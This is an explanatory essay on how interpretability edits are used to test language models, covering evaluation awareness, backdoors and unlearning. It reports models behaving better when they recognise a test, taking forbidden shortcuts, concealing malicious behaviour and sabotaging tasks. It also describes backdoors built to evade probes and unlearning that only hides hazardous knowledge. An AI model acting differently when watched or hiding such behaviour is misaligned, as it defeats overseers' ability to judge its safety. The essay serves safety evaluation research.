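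Damage from an edit is especially likely to hide the concept's effect when misbehaviour takes skill. Suppose a model sabotages its task in 20 of 100 scenarios, and random edits lower this to 10 because the damaged model fails at half its attempts. Removing the model's recognition of the test might raise the number of attempts to 40 but do the same damage, so that only 20 succeed. The tester would see no change, although the concept had a large effect. Testing the edited model on harmless tasks of similar difficulty would help to reveal the damage.

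### Why no change proves little

A concept may have played a part in the unedited model even if removing it changes nothing. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, it took between 44 and 273, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！* (2026). Someone who switched off ten of those neurons would probably still get the right answer, and could wrongly conclude that none of the ten contributed to it.

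A model can also replace lost knowledge with a plausible wrong answer. After an edit to the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model answered Borges instead of García Márquez. A test that only checked whether the model still named a Latin American writer would have missed the change.

Small samples make a null result even weaker. If an edited model misbehaves in none of 50 scenarios, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 6 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), which is far too high for a behaviour such as sabotage.

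A null result is stronger evidence if the same edit changes behavior where the concept is known to matter. For example, a tester could train a copy of the model to behave differently in tests, then check that removing its recognition of tests removes the difference. Asking the model whether it is in a test would be a weaker check, because an edit can change what Claude reports about a text without changing how it uses the text, as the experiments with Spanish passages showed.

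### Suppressing recognition of a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is, so testers want to know how it behaves when it doesn't recognise one.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) reports that the model became more likely during training to remark that a scenario looked like a test. Models rarely go on to do harm after saying this. Testers could discard the transcripts that contain such remarks, but that would not help if the model sometimes recognises a test without saying so.

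The team trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early snapshot with the finished model. On tests of misalignment, several directions became more active, including those for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text. In one set of scenarios, the team measured activity only on the prompts, so Claude's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the increase.

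Suppressing vectors related to evaluation awareness could make Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more. When it misbehaved, it mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and seldom pursued harmful goals of its own. The size of the effect varied with the scenario and the vector. Even with the edit that produced the worst behaviour, Sonnet 4.5 was no more misaligned on these measures than the earlier Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4, and with most edits it did better. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness accounted for some, but not all, of the improvement over those models.

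This is a useful result, but it doesn't put a firm limit on the effect of evaluation awareness. The measured effect is too small if the edits left some awareness in place, and it may be too large if they disturbed the model in other ways. The direction for suspicious content is also active on false statements and invented terms. Suppressing a direction like this one could make a model more gullible, and so more willing to go along with leading scenarios. A tester could distinguish gullibility from lost awareness of being tested by making the same edit while the model handles an ordinary scam email. If the model becomes easier to fool there too, the edit has removed more than its recognition of tests.

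*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's 2026 paper on the J-space, used directions tied to words. It reports that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the J-lens readings during evaluations, and that removing their vectors could bring out malicious behaviour that Claude had otherwise concealed. Nanda's doubt about long answers applies here. Without the vector for "fictional", Claude may be less able to write that the scenario is fictional, and so may miss the reasoning that would have led it to avoid the harmful act. A better test would use scenarios in which the model must act at once, with no room to write such a sentence.

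Testers can also check whether the awareness returns at a later layer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the descriptions. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was in a test but didn't say so. If descriptions of this awareness still appeared after an edit, the tester would know the edit was incomplete. Their absence would be weaker evidence that the edit had worked, because training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions.

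### Removing what training put in

Researchers can also remove concepts to find out why a kind of training worked. In counterfactual reflection training, Anthropic trains Claude to state ethical principles if someone interrupts it and asks it to reflect. Claude then behaves better even when nobody interrupts it, although the training never directly rewards better behaviour. After this training, words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" become active in Claude's J-space, and removing them largely reverses the improvement.

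This fits Anthropic's explanation that the training works by putting those concepts into Claude's silent reasoning. But a return to the old level of behaviour can mislead, so the tester has to make the same edit on the untrained model too. Suppose a model behaves well in 60 per cent of cases before the training and 80 per cent after it, and removing the words brings it back to 60. If the same removal lowers the untrained model from 60 to 40 per cent, the trained model still has its full 20-point advantage, so the words matter to both models and something else explains the gain. If the untrained model stays at 60, the words probably explain the improvement.

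### How often a model notices and how much it matters

How often a model recognises a test does not show how much that recognition changes its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) criticises Anthropic for reporting how often Claude Mythos 5.2 recognised tests while giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. It also credits Anthropic with a serious effort to measure evaluation awareness and with acknowledging that this awareness lowers confidence in the model's safety.

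For the system card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the tools' readings connect evaluation awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

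These percentages are almost no help in predicting how the model would behave without awareness of being tested. Suppose it misbehaves in 1 of 100 transcripts and awareness shaped a choice in 43 others. Without awareness, it would still misbehave in only 1 if awareness had affected just its tone, but in 44 if awareness had prevented misbehaviour every time. Awareness could also increase misbehaviour, because a model may treat harmful actions in a test as harmless. The judge also relies on a tool's readings to infer that awareness shaped a choice, and a model need not use everything the tool can detect in it. Rerunning the same transcripts with the awareness suppressed, and with matched random edits for comparison, would provide more direct evidence.

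Uncertainty about how often models are aware of being evaluated makes this harder. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation of the company's safety assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Editing text instead of activations gives some idea of how large the effect can be. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs of one tempting task. Adding a line at the start of the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered this to 7 per cent. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment covered one fairly obvious trap and took a couple of days, so the exact figures matter less than the difference between the models. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected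 a test in some runs without the added line, so its rate without any suspicion could be above 34 per cent.

Researchers have also edited models' written reasoning. In one experiment, described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, deleting a model's remarks about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour, and inserting such remarks into reasoning that had lacked them reduced it. Both effects were partial. The speaker suggests that several considerations may influence the model's behaviour at once, or that some of the awareness remains after the visible remarks are deleted. Text edits don't push activations far outside their usual range, so if they change behaviour in the same direction as activation edits, general disturbance of the model becomes a less likely explanation for both results.

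### Backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. Steering might seem to let a tester disable it without knowing the trigger.

In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in November 2026 on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about the more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone removed the refusal direction. Removing it changes the model's weights, so a user can't easily tell whether that person also added a backdoor.

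One steering direction came from a probe built with six questions that Anthropic had used in 2024 to detect when backdoored models were about to misbehave. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who doesn't know the trigger can't build it.

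The probe may still be good at detection despite this failure, because the direction that best predicts a model's behaviour need not be one that causes it. The probe may pick up a consequence of the trigger, while a direction built from the trigger acts on something that helps determine the behaviour. A suitable direction may also exist, since a different method might have found one.

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's written answers. For example, if an edit gives each token a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, a one-letter answer has no error 99 per cent of the time, but a 200-token answer has none only 13 per cent of the time, assuming the errors are independent. A tester who checked the edited model only with multiple-choice questions could therefore think that steering had disabled a backdoor, when the model had merely become unable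 to write any coherent answer.

Other methods have had more success with known attacks. *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation* (2026) describes a method that compares pairs of prompts containing the same backdoor. The prompts' activations can hold the same harmless content in different proportions, and the method uses this difference to find a steering direction. It protected effectively against several leading attacks. This is good evidence that steering can suppress some backdoors, so the results from the 16 models do not establish a general limit.

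It is easier to verify that a backdoor has been suppressed than to find one. But a tester who doesn't have the trigger can't see whether an edit worked, because a backdoored model usually behaves normally without the trigger both before and after the edit. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the tester knows the harmful action. They trained steering vectors to produce that action without the trigger, then compared the vectors with sparse-autoencoder directions to work out what the trigger might be. They considered only meaningful triggers, such as the year being 2028, not arbitrary strings. The approach worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

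Even a successful vector of this kind is weak evidence of a backdoor, because gradient descent may also find a vector that produces the same action in a clean model. Running the same search on a clean model would show whether the result is specific to the suspect model.

Some techniques in the *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* benchmark could flag a poisoned model, but none could consistently reveal its backdoor, which gives little reason to expect a reliable method soon. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes a harder case, in which a backdoored model is trained to have the same activations as a clean one on the poisoned examples. If that training succeeds at the layer a tester inspects, no probe or direction at that layer can reveal the backdoor on those examples.

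### Hidden and removed knowledge

Developers sometimes train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, a process called unlearning. They usually judge success by how badly the model then answers questions about the subject. A low score shows that the model no longer gives the right answers in that format, but the model may still have the knowledge.

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had undergone unlearning for WMDP-cyber, a set of multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Some models scored close to 25 per cent, about the same as guessing among four options. But 凤凰网 reports that when the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions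 they had answered correctly before unlearning.

That is strong evidence that much of the information remained. A comparison with a model that was never trained on the material would strengthen it, because the wording of a correct answer can raise its probability even in such a model.

All 23 models are published checkpoints, so the changes are in their weights, and none relies on an edit to activations at one layer while it runs. Four of the methods (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR) seem to leave most of the computation of an answer intact and suppress the answer near the output. In other models, text about cybersecurity acts like a backdoor's trigger and disrupts the computation. The methods behind these other models had some of the lowest scores on the usual test, so a lower score did not indicate more thorough removal.

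RMU, a method published with the WMDP benchmark, comes closer to steering. It trains the weights so that hazardous text pushes the activations at one chosen layer towards a random direction. But it still changes the weights, and unlike linear erasure, it doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will fail to recover the knowledge.

The results therefore provide little evidence about how well linear erasure itself would remove hazardous knowledge, but they show how much a conclusion can depend on the test. A Microsoft study from the same month supports this. In *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) report that standard tests suggested a model had forgotten specific information, but changing the questions and using strategic prompts suggested otherwise. A low score on one set of questions shows only that the model fails that test. To claim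 that the knowledge is gone, a developer would need to find the same failure when the questions and the scoring change, and to show that the model does about as badly as one that never learned the material.
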